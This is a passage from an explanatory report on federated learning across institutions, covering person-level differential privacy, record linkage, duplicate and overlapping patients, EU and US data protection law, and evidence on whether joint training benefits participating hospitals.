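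## What if one person has records at several institutions?

When a table is split by rows, one person can still have records at several institutions. Liu and colleagues gave each institution its own privacy budget, but they restricted their analysis to people with at most one record in the combined data, such as students who each attend one school. This assumption fails for patients who change hospitals and customers with cards from two banks. Their total privacy loss can exceed any single institution's ε, and their duplicate records can make a model look more accurate than it is.

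### How many people institutions share

*Assessing the impact of privacy-preserving record linkage on record overlap* (Marsolo, Kiernan and colleagues, 2022) counted the overlap in PCORnet, a US research network of health systems and insurers. Its 170.4 million patient records belonged to 138.8 million people, about 18% of whom had records at more than one partner. Some of this overlap is between a hospital and a patient's insurer, which hold different kinds of records and would not normally form a horizontal partition.

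The number of patients that institutions share depends heavily on how close they are to each other. Most pairs of PCORnet partners had almost no patients in common, and a four-site pilot described in *Establishing a framework for privacy-preserving record linkage* found only 0.1% of patients at two sites. But in *Deploying the REACHnet Multi-State EHR-Based Network for Disease Surveillance (MENDS) node* (Tumusiime, Rudov and colleagues, 2026), 30% to 60% of the patients of smaller health systems also appeared at a larger system nearby, and 11% to 14% of the larger system's patients appeared at a smaller one. A federation of neighbouring hospitals is therefore likely to have many shared patients.

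### From one record to all of a person's records

Suppose training is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one record, and a person has k records. Removing the records one at a time applies the guarantee k times. For two records, if d′ is the dataset without either of them,

Pr[M(d) in S] ≤ e^ε × (e^ε × Pr[M(d′) in S] + δ) + δ.

Each further record multiplies everything inside the brackets by e^ε again, including the δ terms. For k records, this gives the group-privacy formula

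Pr[M(d) in S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(d′) in S] + k e^((k−1)ε) δ.

In *ULDP-FL*, Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) calculated how quickly the guarantee weakens for a typical DP-SGD run with 100,000 steps, a 1% sampling rate, σ = 5 and δ = 0.00001.

| Records per person | ε for the whole person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 |
| 32 | about 2,100 |
| 64 | about 11,400 |

Multiplying 2.85 by 32 gives only 91, but the second term of the formula would then be about 10^35. No probability exceeds 1, so the guarantee would be meaningless. To end with a δ of 0.00001, the calculation has to start from a far smaller δ, which means a larger ε if the noise stays the same.

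These values are upper bounds on the leakage, and nobody has shown that an attacker could learn that much. Kato and colleagues converted the privacy guarantee for the same training run in two ways and got results that differed by up to about a factor of three, so some of the increase comes from the method of calculation. Still, an ε of 2,100 is too large to give a patient any meaningful privacy guarantee.

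The number of institutions matters less than the number of records. If a person has one record at each of k institutions, and each institution adds its own noise to provide an (ε, δ) guarantee, the basic rule for combining guarantees gives a total of (kε, kδ). For example, a patient at two hospitals that each use ε = 1 has a total ε of 2. But a bank customer may have hundreds of records at a single bank, one for each payment.

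In *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, Liu and Li (2026) asked how many institutions an attacker would need to identify someone. In their simplest model, each institution gives one yes-or-no answer about the person and sometimes reverses it at random. The attacker needs on the order of log(n)/ε² answers, where n is the number of candidates. For a million candidates and ε = 1, their formula gives a threshold of very roughly 125 institutions, more than most federations have. An attacker who had already narrowed the candidates to 1,000 would need about half as many.

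Liu and Li also show that an institution cannot judge the risk from its own output alone. Suppose the secret is whether a patient's test results at two hospitals differ, and each result is equally likely to be positive or negative whether or not they differ. One hospital's answer then reveals nothing about the secret. But if both hospitals answer with ε = 1, an attacker who compares the answers will guess the secret correctly 61% of the time instead of 50%.

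### Limiting a person's total influence

Person-level privacy applies the definition of differential privacy to all of a person's records, wherever they are held. One simple approach is to clip each institution's whole update to a length C. But someone with records at all K institutions could then move the sum of the updates by K × C, so the noise would have to be K times as large as it would be for someone with records at only one.

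The main method in *ULDP-FL* clips each person's contribution instead:

1. The server sends the shared model to every institution.
2. Each institution trains a separate copy for each person, using only that person's records.
3. It clips each person's update to length C and multiplies it by a weight. A person's weights at all the institutions add up to 1.
4. It adds up the weighted updates and adds its share of the noise.
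5. The server receives the total through secure aggregation and uses it to change the shared model.

Because the weights add up to 1, one person can change the total by at most C, however many records they have. The method therefore avoids the group-privacy formula, and nobody has to delete records to meet a per-person limit.

The simplest choice is to give each of the K institutions a weight of 1/K. Suppose a patient has three records at hospital A, one at hospital B and none at the other two hospitals. With weights of ¼ each, half of the patient's permitted influence goes to hospitals that have none of their records. Weights of ¾ for A and ¼ for B would use all of it. Kato and colleagues found that weighting by record count made training converge faster, especially when there were many institutions and people's records were concentrated at a few of them.

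### Choosing the weights privately

To calculate the weight of ¾, hospital A needs the patient's total of four records, which would reveal that the patient has also been elsewhere. Kato and colleagues designed a protocol to hide it:

1. The hospitals agree on a secret random number r for each patient, which the server does not know. Hospital A computes 3r and hospital B computes r, in modular arithmetic.
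2. They add masks that cancel in the sum, so the server learns only 4r. Without r, it cannot tell that the total is four.
3. The server computes 1/(4r), encrypts it and sends it to the hospitals. The encryption is necessary because the hospitals know r and could otherwise work out the total.
4. Hospital A multiplies the encrypted number by 3r and by its clipped update. The r cancels, which leaves an encryption of ¾ of the update. Hospital B does the same and gets ¼ of its own.
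5. The hospitals add noise and masks, and the server decrypts only the sum.

The protocol assumes that nobody colludes. A hospital that gave the server its values of r would reveal every patient's total number of records.

### Accuracy and computing time

Kato and colleagues tested the method on card fraud, handwritten digits, the heart-disease data and breast cancer survival. They assigned the records to imaginary people, so the tests do not show how real patients' records are spread across institutions. With the same noise setting, clipping each institution's update as a whole gave much lower accuracy than clipping each person's updates. Ordinary DP-SGD was sometimes more accurate than the new method, but its ε for a whole person was usually very large. The group-privacy formula gave a reasonable ε only for a large dataset in which nobody contributed more than two records.

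The new method still converged more slowly than training without privacy and reached lower accuracy. It did particularly badly when 100 people each had only one or two kinds of digit, though the problem was smaller with 10,000 people. The problem resembles the drift caused by label shift between hospitals, except that here the labels differ between people. It could be worse with medical data, because a patient's records may all have the same label. Taking one gradient step per person avoids local drift, but Kato and colleagues found that this version converged more slowly.

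Training a copy of the model for every person also takes more computing, and encryption adds further computing in proportion to the number of parameters and people. Calculating the private weights took a practical amount of time for the two medical datasets, using models with fewer than 100 parameters and 10 or 100 imaginary people. Kato and colleagues leave networks with millions of parameters to future work.

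An earlier approach protected all of a person's records within each institution separately. When *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) tested it, accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing.

### Matching people without exchanging names

Kato and colleagues assume that the institutions have already matched their records and given each person a common identifier. The assumption is somewhat circular, because the institutions have to find out who appears in several datasets before they can protect those people.

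Dividing the limit C on each patient's influence equally among the institutions would avoid most of the problem. If each of four hospitals limits every patient's contribution to C/4, no patient can change the total by more than C, even if the hospitals never compare patients. But a patient who attends only one hospital then has a quarter of the influence the limit allows, while the noise stays the same. Matching patients across institutions therefore mainly improves accuracy, and it helps most when there are many institutions and few shared patients.

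In private record linkage, each institution usually starts by turning details such as name, sex and date of birth into a code that is hard to reverse. A third party then looks for identical codes. PCORnet used up to six codes per patient, each made from a different combination of details, and counted two records as a match if most of the available codes agreed. One team received the codes and another the clinical data, so neither had both. The matching still depended on accurate details, and some partners had entered dummy social security numbers for many patients, which appears to have produced large clusters of false matches.

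*Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* (Bell, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) tests a commercial tool on two Los Angeles health systems whose main hospitals are five miles apart. About 29% of the 849,157 patients in the study appeared to have records at both. The results depended heavily on how strict the matching was.

| Matching threshold | Shared patients found | Matches that were correct |
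|---|---|---|
| 98 (strict) | 31% | 100% |
| 95 | 92% | 99.4% |
| 90 (permissive) | 97% | 98.7% |

The middle column may be too favourable because it leaves out shared patients whom both this tool and the hospitals' existing system missed.

For person-level privacy, a missed match is worse than a false one. With weights based on record counts, a patient whom the tool mistakes for two people can move the total by 2C, which weakens that patient's privacy as much as halving the noise would. A false match makes two people share one person's influence, which reduces accuracy but leaves both protected. A project that needs the privacy guarantee should therefore prefer the permissive threshold, though the guarantee would still be weaker for patients whose records the tool failed to match.

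Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. For example, both can scramble their entries with the same secret key, so that equal entries produce equal codes, and have a third party without the key compare the codes. This method works better for exact identifiers than for names, which may contain typing errors. With more than two institutions, a person may have records at only some of them, so Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)*, compare every pair of institutions. For 50 participants with 2¹⁹ entries each (about 524,000), the faster version of their method took 19 minutes and the slower one about two hours.

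The intersection can itself be sensitive. If a general hospital runs this protocol with an HIV clinic, the hospital learns which of its patients attend the clinic, and noise added later during training cannot undo that. An independent matching service could instead give each patient a random identifier without telling the institutions which patients they share. The institutions would then have to trust the service, which would know which codes occurred at both places.

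### Counting the same patient twice

If two hospitals hold the same record, ordinary federated training includes it in both hospitals' losses, so that patient gets twice the weight in the pooled objective of someone with one record. If patients who attend several hospitals are sicker than average, training will give too much weight to sicker patients.

Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar trained language models on data containing 10% to 30% duplicates. Removing the duplicates reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by up to 19.6%, and training time by up to 28%. These figures may not hold for classifiers of patient records. *Deduplication-while-Training* (2026) removes duplicates during training instead of beforehand, and was also tested on short texts.

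Hospital records are harder to deduplicate because two hospitals rarely hold identical copies. They may have seen the patient years apart, and one may have recorded a disease that the other did not know about. When Marsolo and colleagues added insurance claims to the hospital records of the same patients, the recorded frequency of every clinical characteristic they checked, including diabetes and heart failure, rose by 63% to 173%. A shared patient could therefore be a positive example at one hospital and a negative example at another, and deleting one of the two records at random might leave the wrong label.

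### The same patient in training and test data

A test is supposed to measure accuracy on people whose records were not used to train the model. If hospital A tests the model on a patient whose record hospital B used for training, the model may do well because it has memorized that record.

*Addressing overfitting bias due to sample overlap in polygenic risk scoring* (Jeong, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for a genetic score that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The score used statistics from an international consortium, and 327 people in the consortium's data were also in the test study. The ROC-AUC was 0.915 for those people and 0.712 for the others. Consent rules and institutional restrictions made it hard to remove the overlap, and the consortium's individual records were not public. Jeong and colleagues instead subtracted the shared people's estimated contribution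 from the consortium's statistics, which lowered the ROC-AUC for those 327 people to 0.726.

The effect would probably be smaller for a logistic regression with 14 parameters, which can store much less about each person than a score based on many genetic variants. But image classifiers also score higher when the same patients appear in both the training and test data. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) examined a public collection of brain scans merged from three sources. They found that 79% of the test images had a copy in the training data, although the curator had announced that duplicates were gone. When they kept all of a patient's known images on the same side of the split, accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points lower than in their earlier test, which had only kept duplicates together.

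Hospitals can prevent much of this without matching patients' records. In *Stratified cross-validation for unbiased and privacy-preserving federated learning*, Bey, Goussault and colleagues (2020) propose that all hospitals assign patients to training or test groups by the same rule, such as a hash of a personal identifier. Two records of one patient then land in the same group if the identifier is the same at both hospitals. In their simulation of five hospitals, where 17% of the records were duplicates, random assignment overestimated accuracy, and assignment by a shared characteristic prevented this. But when that characteristic was closely related to the outcome, the test underestimated accuracy, because the model had trained on different kinds of patients from those in the test group. Dividing patients by age could cause this problem, but a hash of the date of birth should mix the ages.

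Shared patients can also bias the comparison between federated and local training. When hospital A's test patients also have records at hospital B, the federated model benefits from training on those records, but a model trained only at A does not. The federated model may therefore seem better even if it predicts no more accurately for new patients. The bias is likely to be greatest for a small hospital near a large one, where the overlap is highest and the small hospital has the most to gain from joining.

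## Does keeping records in place satisfy data protection law?

Keeping records in place makes it easier to comply with data protection law, but the law still applies. A hospital that trains a classifier on its own patients' records is processing personal data, even if no record leaves the building. The updates it sends and the finished model may also be personal data, depending on what someone could recover from them.

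### What stops institutions from pooling records

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information relating to an identifiable person. It prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent, or research under a law that provides safeguards. Pooling records is therefore not illegal in itself, but every hospital needs a legal ground for handing over its records, and the rules for research differ between countries.

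The US health privacy rule, issued under a law called HIPAA, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors. A hospital may share identifiable records for research if the patients authorise it or a review board waives the need for authorisation. Under a contract, it may also share records without names and other direct identifiers, and it may share de-identified records freely. To de-identify records, the hospital either removes 18 kinds of identifier or has an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes this step's purpose as legal rather than technical.

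Other obstacles are commercial. A bank may have a lawful way to share its fraud records but not want its competitors to see them. Federated training helps here because the bank keeps its records. It helps less if a bank or hospital has no legal ground to train a classifier on its records, since local training uses them for the same purpose.

### When an update is personal data

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote its 2025 report on federated learning with the Spanish data protection agency. The report is not a formal policy position. The EDPS asks whether anyone could extract information about an individual from the updates. It considers reconstructing the training data difficult and expects attacks to recover only a fraction of it, which fits the attack experiments described earlier. But it warns against assuming that updates are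 anonymous, and wants each project to settle the question before training begins.

The main legal benefit is data minimisation, the principle that organisations should process no more personal data than they need. The server receives parameters instead of records, although each hospital still uses just as many records on its own premises. Nobody else can reuse the records for a new purpose, and a break-in at one hospital is unlikely to expose every patient. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, and the EDPS adds that these advantages can help a hospital show in that assessment that its project is proportionate.

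A federated project also has more to assess than a pooled one, because it has to check whether the local models that the hospitals exchange reveal personal data, as well as the finished model. The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) similarly recommends assessing what an attacker could learn from gradients, from a single participant's update and from changes to the model over time. It recommends adding other privacy techniques if these could expose identifiable information.

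### When a trained model is anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out a test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- someone extracts that person's data from the model itself;
- someone obtains that person's data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

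For a model to count as anonymous, the EDPB says the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it must be "insignificant". Regulators have to consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, time and technology required and any other information an attacker might have. A model that only a hospital's staff can use may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download, but its owner still has to consider the possibility of a leak.

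The owner must also document its evidence that the model is anonymous. The EDPB suggests including the ratio of training data to parameters, any use of differential privacy and the results of attack tests. Passing an attack test shows only that the model resists the attacks tested. If the documents do not show that the anonymisation was effective, the regulator can find that the owner has breached its duty of accountability.

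Suppose five hospitals with 2,000 patients each train the heart-disease logistic regression from the first section. They have about 714 patients for each of its 14 parameters, so it would be hard to recover any one patient's record from the trained model. An image network with 11 million parameters would have about 1,100 parameters for each patient, so the hospitals would need much stronger evidence that records can't be recovered from it.

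The test applies to every person, so a low average risk is not enough when some patients are far more exposed than others, as they were in Knolle and colleagues' experiments. If one patient in 1,000 were highly exposed, that would be ten of the 10,000 patients across the five hospitals. The hospitals could still argue that the attack would take more effort than anyone is reasonably likely to make.

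### Personal data for one party, anonymous for another

Under a ruling by the EU Court of Justice, whether updates count as personal data depends partly on who receives them. The case, EDPS v SRB, concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular collapsed, the agency hired the consultancy Deloitte to assess whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings (Chiara, 2025). It later sent Deloitte some of the shareholders' and creditors' comments, with codes in place of names, and kept the key to the codes.

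The court ruled in September 2025 that such pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the people who wrote the comments, the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte while remaining personal data for the agency. But the agency still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because the court assessed that duty from the agency's position. By the same reasoning, a hospital should probably tell its patients who runs the server, even if the operator cannot identify anyone.

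In July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation that follow this approach. They would replace the 2014 guidance on which Opinion 28/2024 partly relies, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation closed on 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

For the five hospitals, the likely results are as follows, though a regulator would decide each case on its evidence.

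| Information | Holder | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | The patients' own hospital | Personal data |
| Gradient from one patient | Server | Personal data if the patient is identifiable from the recovered record |
| One hospital's update after many steps on 2,000 patients | Server | Depends on the network and the attack tests |
| Sum of five such updates, under secure aggregation | Server | More likely to be anonymous |
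| Logistic regression with 14 parameters | Anyone | Probably anonymous |
| Large image network | Anyone | Uncertain without strong evidence |

Anonymity can also be temporary. A server that stores today's updates may be able to recover more information from them in ten years, so the hospitals have good reason to require it to delete each update after use.

### Who is responsible, and on what legal basis

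The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Each hospital is the controller of its own records. If the five hospitals together choose the purpose, the columns and the training method, they are probably also joint controllers of the training. They can be joint controllers without seeing each other's records, because the EU Court of Justice ruled in a 2018 case about Facebook pages that joint controllers need not all have access to the data.

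Joint controllers must agree who does what, but a patient can exercise their rights against any of them. If the updates are personal data, a company that only runs the server on the hospitals' instructions would be a processor, with fewer duties than a controller. If it also wants the model for its own products, it is probably a controller too. The EDPB wants the parties to settle these roles before processing begins.

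Each hospital also needs a legal basis for training, as well as an exception to the ban on processing health data. A public hospital might rely on a task in the public interest, together with its country's research law. A private one might rely on its legitimate interests, which requires it to show that:

1. the interest is lawful, specific and real;
2. the processing is necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the purpose;
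3. the patients' interests and rights do not outweigh it.

Federated training helps most with the second condition. It could make pooling harder to justify if a project can get nearly the same accuracy without moving any records. Opinion 28/2024 offers hospitals limited help. It discusses legitimate interests at length but leaves out the exceptions for health data, and the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interests when performing their official tasks.

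### When a patient objects after training

Before training, a hospital can leave out the records of patients who object. The EDPB therefore suggests waiting a reasonable period between assembling the data and using it, and offering an unconditional opt-out.

Deleting a patient's record after training does not remove its influence on the model. HLC's *AI and federated learning*, a law firm's briefing on drug development, lists as a benefit that withdrawn consent affects only the local site. This is true of the record, but withdrawal also affects the shared model unless that model is anonymous. If it is, the GDPR does not apply to the model, and the hospitals can keep using it unchanged.

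If the model is not anonymous, removing one patient's influence exactly can mean retraining at all five hospitals. The patient's record affected hospital A's first update, which changed the shared model the other four received and therefore their next updates. Unlearning techniques try to remove that influence with less work, and the EDPB mentions them as a possible response when a model has memorised personal data.

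Classifiers that need only sums are easier to correct, because the hospital can subtract the patient's contribution. But the subtraction can reveal the patient's data. In the earlier decision-tree example, 35 patients were ill and had tested positive. If that count fell to 34 after one person's request, anyone who saw both totals and knew who had made the request would learn that person's test result and diagnosis. Secure aggregation would not help, since it reveals the totals. The hospitals could reduce the risk by processing several requests together.

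The right to erasure has limits. For example, a hospital can refuse a request if deletion would seriously impair research. Withdrawing consent also does not make earlier training unlawful. A patient with records at two hospitals may have to be removed from both, which is difficult if the hospitals do not know that they share the patient.

Unlawful training at one hospital can affect the other four. A regulator may order the hospital to delete the records it used, or even the model, after weighing the risk to patients, the seriousness of the breach and whether the remedy, including retraining, is feasible. If the model still contains personal data, each hospital should check that the others trained lawfully before it uses the model. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect its later use.

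### Who answers for bias

Each hospital that uses the classifier on its patients is responsible for processing their data fairly, even if the training records were held elsewhere. If joint controllers cause damage by breaking the GDPR, each one responsible can be liable to the patient for the full amount and then recover a share from the others. The EU's AI Act classes many medical systems as high-risk and places further duties on the provider, which is the party that develops a system and puts it into use under its own name. The hospitals therefore need to decide which of them, or which joint body, is the provider. EU legislators provisionally agreed in May 2026 on a new timetable for the high-risk rules, according to Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

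The EDPS recommends that institutions prepare their data consistently, monitor who is represented in it and rebalance it locally where necessary. Institutions can also measure some kinds of bias without pooling records, because they can calculate error rates from counts alone. Suppose each of the five hospitals has four patients from a minority group who are ill. Four patients are too few to judge the classifier, but if the hospitals combine their counts and find that it missed eight of the 20, they have reason to investigate. The counts depend on the hospitals' own diagnoses, however, so they would not reveal whether all five tend to overlook the disease in this group.

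### Does the law treat updates too strictly?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if somebody else could. This would have given a server operator a clearer argument that the updates it receives are anonymous to it.

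Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". *Context Is Not a Loophole* (2026) warns that if anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep processing personal data under heavier and more opaque arrangements. Neither discusses federated updates, but the warning about anonymisation applies to them. If hospitals must treat a masked sum like a patient record, with the same contracts and restrictions on sending it abroad, they have less reason to pay for secure aggregation.

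The regulators replied that the proposal would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as the head of the EDPS put it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that they see the proposal as a selective reading of the SRB ruling. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that they fear it would encourage organisations to look for loopholes.

For federated learning, the critics seem right about the cost of uncertainty, since a small hospital can hardly afford to run attack tests on every model. But a new definition would not remove that cost, because whether the server can identify a patient would still depend on the network, the number of records and the attacks available. The SRB ruling already gives hospitals some legal benefit for hiding their updates.

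The proposal has lost much of its support. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The position would also allow the use of sensitive data to train AI models under new safeguards, which could matter more to hospitals. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so the existing definition still applies. Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that one of the members leading Parliament's work on the proposal opposes changing the definition.

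### The European Health Data Space

Another EU law, the European Health Data Space regulation, will give researchers a way to use health records without each hospital's agreement. It came into force in March 2025, but its main rules on research use apply only from March 2029, and later for some kinds of data. Researchers will then be able to apply to a public body for a permit, and hospitals will have to supply the records the permit covers. Hospitals will no longer be able to refuse for commercial reasons alone, although the law protects trade secrets. Patients can opt out, but this does not affect permits already granted.

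Researchers will have to work in a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal data. Training algorithms is a permitted purpose, but researchers will be able to take out a trained classifier only if it is anonymous. Federated training may remain useful where records from different countries stay in separate environments. Until 2029, hospitals that want to train a classifier together have to rely on the GDPR and their national laws.

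## Does training together help the institutions that take part?

Training together usually helps institutions that have few records or weak models of their own. Large institutions often gain little, and some end up with a worse model than they could have trained alone.

Only a small minority of studies of this question use a real network, in which each institution trains on its own computers. In the rest, one team holds all the records and simulates a network by training as if they were in separate places. Those records may come from real institutions, or the researchers may have divided up a single dataset or generated synthetic records.

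### Testing a model when the test labels are private

Each institution can set aside some labelled records, test the shared model on them and report only the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. Adding up these counts gives the same overall accuracy as testing the model on the pooled records.

ROC-AUC is harder to combine because it compares every positive record with every negative one, including records held by different institutions. Each institution therefore usually calculates its own ROC-AUC. This also prevents a misleadingly good result. If a disease were common at one hospital and rare at another, a model that only recognised the hospital would correctly rank most pairs with one record from each.

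In *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing*, Soltan, Thakur and colleagues (2024) tested a model this way in a real network of four UK hospital groups. They sent each group a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that costs £45 to £85, with the software already installed. Oxford, Portsmouth and Birmingham trained a neural network to detect COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests. Oxford, Portsmouth and Bedfordshire then tested it on patients from the second wave of the pandemic and sent summary results to the server.

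Bedfordshire took no part in training, so its result indicates how the model might perform at a new hospital. Leave-one-institution-out testing repeats this for every institution, each time training on the others and testing on the one left out. It also estimates how well the model would perform for an institution that free-rides by using the finished model without contributing to it.

The testers also have to choose a decision threshold, the cutoff for a positive prediction. Soltan and colleagues wanted the model to detect 85% of infected patients, a sensitivity of 85%. Oxford and Portsmouth each used the threshold that achieved this on their own earlier patients. Bedfordshire had no threshold of its own, so the server sent it the average of the thresholds from the three groups that had trained the model.

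| Hospital group | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | its own | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Portsmouth | its own | 77.2% | 82.3% |
| Bedfordshire | average of three groups | 89.7% | 76.6% |

Oxford and Portsmouth fell short of the 85% sensitivity target. At Oxford, the model missed about 80 more of the 1,916 infected patients than it would have at 85%. Bedfordshire did better with a borrowed threshold, but it had only 145 infected patients, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 84% to 94%.

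The partners also have to trust each other's reports. Soltan and colleagues checked what Bedfordshire reported by copying its data to the server and repeating the test, which most federations could not do.

To decide whether joining is worthwhile, an institution should compare the shared model with the best model it can train alone, testing both on the same test records. Where possible, comparing the shared model with one trained on pooled records shows how much accuracy is lost through federated training.

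Federated training can make results worse for some institutions even when the average across institutions improves. Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards practical federated learning and evaluation for medical prediction models*, trained a prostate cancer model on data from 11 hospitals in a simulated network. The average ROC-AUC was 0.840 for local training and 0.842 for federated training, but the three largest hospitals, which had 61% of the patients, did clearly worse with the federated model.

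### Weaker centres gained more

*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) reports a more even benefit among the 25 donation centres of INTERVAL, the British blood donation trial. The researchers simulated a network of the centres, using real data from 54,446 blood samples given by 35,315 donors. Each centre trained a small neural network to predict iron deficiency from a routine blood count, first alone and then with the others. The joint training used FedMAP, the personalised method from the two-site iron-deficiency project.

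Federated training raised the mean ROC-AUC from 0.845 with local training to 0.872 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.019 to 0.036), the same as with pooled training. Of the 25 centres, 24 improved, and the one that did slightly worse had the best local model, with a ROC-AUC of 0.898.

The correlation between a centre's local ROC-AUC and its gain was −0.74, so centres with weaker models tended to gain more. Part of this correlation arises because the gain is the federated score minus the local score, so a centre whose local model scored badly by chance will seem both to have a weak model and to have gained a lot. The spread of the scores avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. The standard deviation between centres fell from 0.029 to 0.020, and the gap between the best and worst regions of England fell from 0.117 to 0.065.

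Size probably matters too, with smaller institutions gaining more. In the two-site project, the whole blood service took part as one institution, with about 31,000 training records, and training with Amsterdam raised its ROC-AUC by only 0.011. The 25 centres averaged about 2,200 samples each and gained 0.027. This comparison is rough because the two projects used different networks and partners. The centres were also probably more alike than unrelated hospitals, because they all took part in the same trial, which tested everyone's ferritin.

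### When local models are already good

Denmark and Norway, which both have national registries, had little to gain from training a model together. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used Danish and Norwegian records to predict who would die within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. The data were real, but the researchers ran the system on a single local network. The table gives the ROC-AUC of three logistic regressions, with 95% confidence intervals.

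| Model | Danish patients | Norwegian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.805 (0.789–0.822) | 0.791 (0.763–0.816) |
| Danish | 0.806 (0.789–0.823) | 0.791 (0.764–0.815) |
| Norwegian | 0.784 (0.766–0.801) | 0.802 (0.777–0.827) |

Each country's own model scored slightly higher on that country's data than the federated model did, but the differences were well within the confidence intervals. The federated model behaved almost exactly like the Danish one. Denmark's narrower intervals suggest that it had more data, in which case weighting by record count would have given it more influence on the federated model.

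Wiqvist and colleagues conclude that federated learning improved generalisability. They base this on the gap between each model's scores in the two countries, which was 0.014 for the federated model, 0.015 for the Danish model and 0.018 for the Norwegian one. These gaps are too similar to support the conclusion. The measure is also poor, because a model that guessed at random in both countries would have a gap of about zero. Testing the models in a third country would be more informative, and Wiqvist and colleagues list the lack of such a test as a limitation.

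Larger networks of institutions can also fail to benefit. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) trained a foundation model, a general-purpose model that hospitals can then use for many predictions. They used real records from 122,251 intensive-care stays at three US health systems (University of Chicago and Northwestern in Chicago, and Beth Israel in Boston), but simulated the network connecting them.

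The researchers turned each stay into a sequence of events, such as a laboratory test or a transfer between departments, and trained a network with 76.9 million parameters to predict the next event. Each health system then ran the first 24 hours of its patients' stays through this network and trained logistic regressions on the output to predict 12 later outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over those outcomes. The researchers compared this approach with LightGBM, a conventional method that combines many decision trees.

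| Training | University of Chicago | Northwestern | Beth Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, local | 0.787 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
| Event model, local, one pass | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Event model, federated, one pass | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| Event model, pooled, one pass | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |
| Event model, local, five passes | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.821 |
| Event model, pooled, five passes | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.824 |

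The federated row shows results for a version of FedAvg that carries over part of the previous round's change. It did about as well as plain local training and no better than LightGBM trained on a health system's own records. Training on the local records for five passes, with extra safeguards against overfitting, helped more than adding the other systems' records for a single pass. Burkhart and colleagues did not run the federated version for five passes, so it might have improved too. But even pooling the records raised the five-pass local models' scores by only 0.003 to 0.009.

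The event model was more useful when a hospital had little data. When a model trained at one health system was used at another, performance fell by an average of 0.079 with LightGBM and 0.025 with the five-pass event model. A health system with few records also did better with an event model trained jointly by the other two than with one trained on its own data. Burkhart and colleagues found that local training became competitive at around 3,000 examples, though this number varied by health system and measure.

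### Adding more sites

Adding participants does not necessarily improve the model. In *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026) tested their federated learning platform, FL-Net, with 3 to 50 simulated sites on one server. The task was to predict which US diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers created the sites by splitting one dataset of real patients into 130 equal pieces and treating each piece as a clinic.

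Joint training beat local training on the participating clinics' own test records. On 26 clinics that had not taken part, the federated model scored a ROC-AUC of 0.603 after training with 10 sites, compared with 0.555 for the pooled model. With 50 sites, the federated model scored 0.597 and the pooled model 0.613. The federated model scored higher with 5, 10, 25 and 33 sites, and the pooled model scored higher with 3, 40 and 50. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so much of this variation may be chance.

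Süwer and colleagues report that the federated model's gain on the unseen clinics grew from 0.041 with three sites to 0.097 with 50. The model scored 0.597 with 50 sites, so the gain must have been measured from 0.5, which is chance. Even the best pooled model was not far above chance. The columns probably contain too little information about who will return to hospital, and adding sites cannot correct that.

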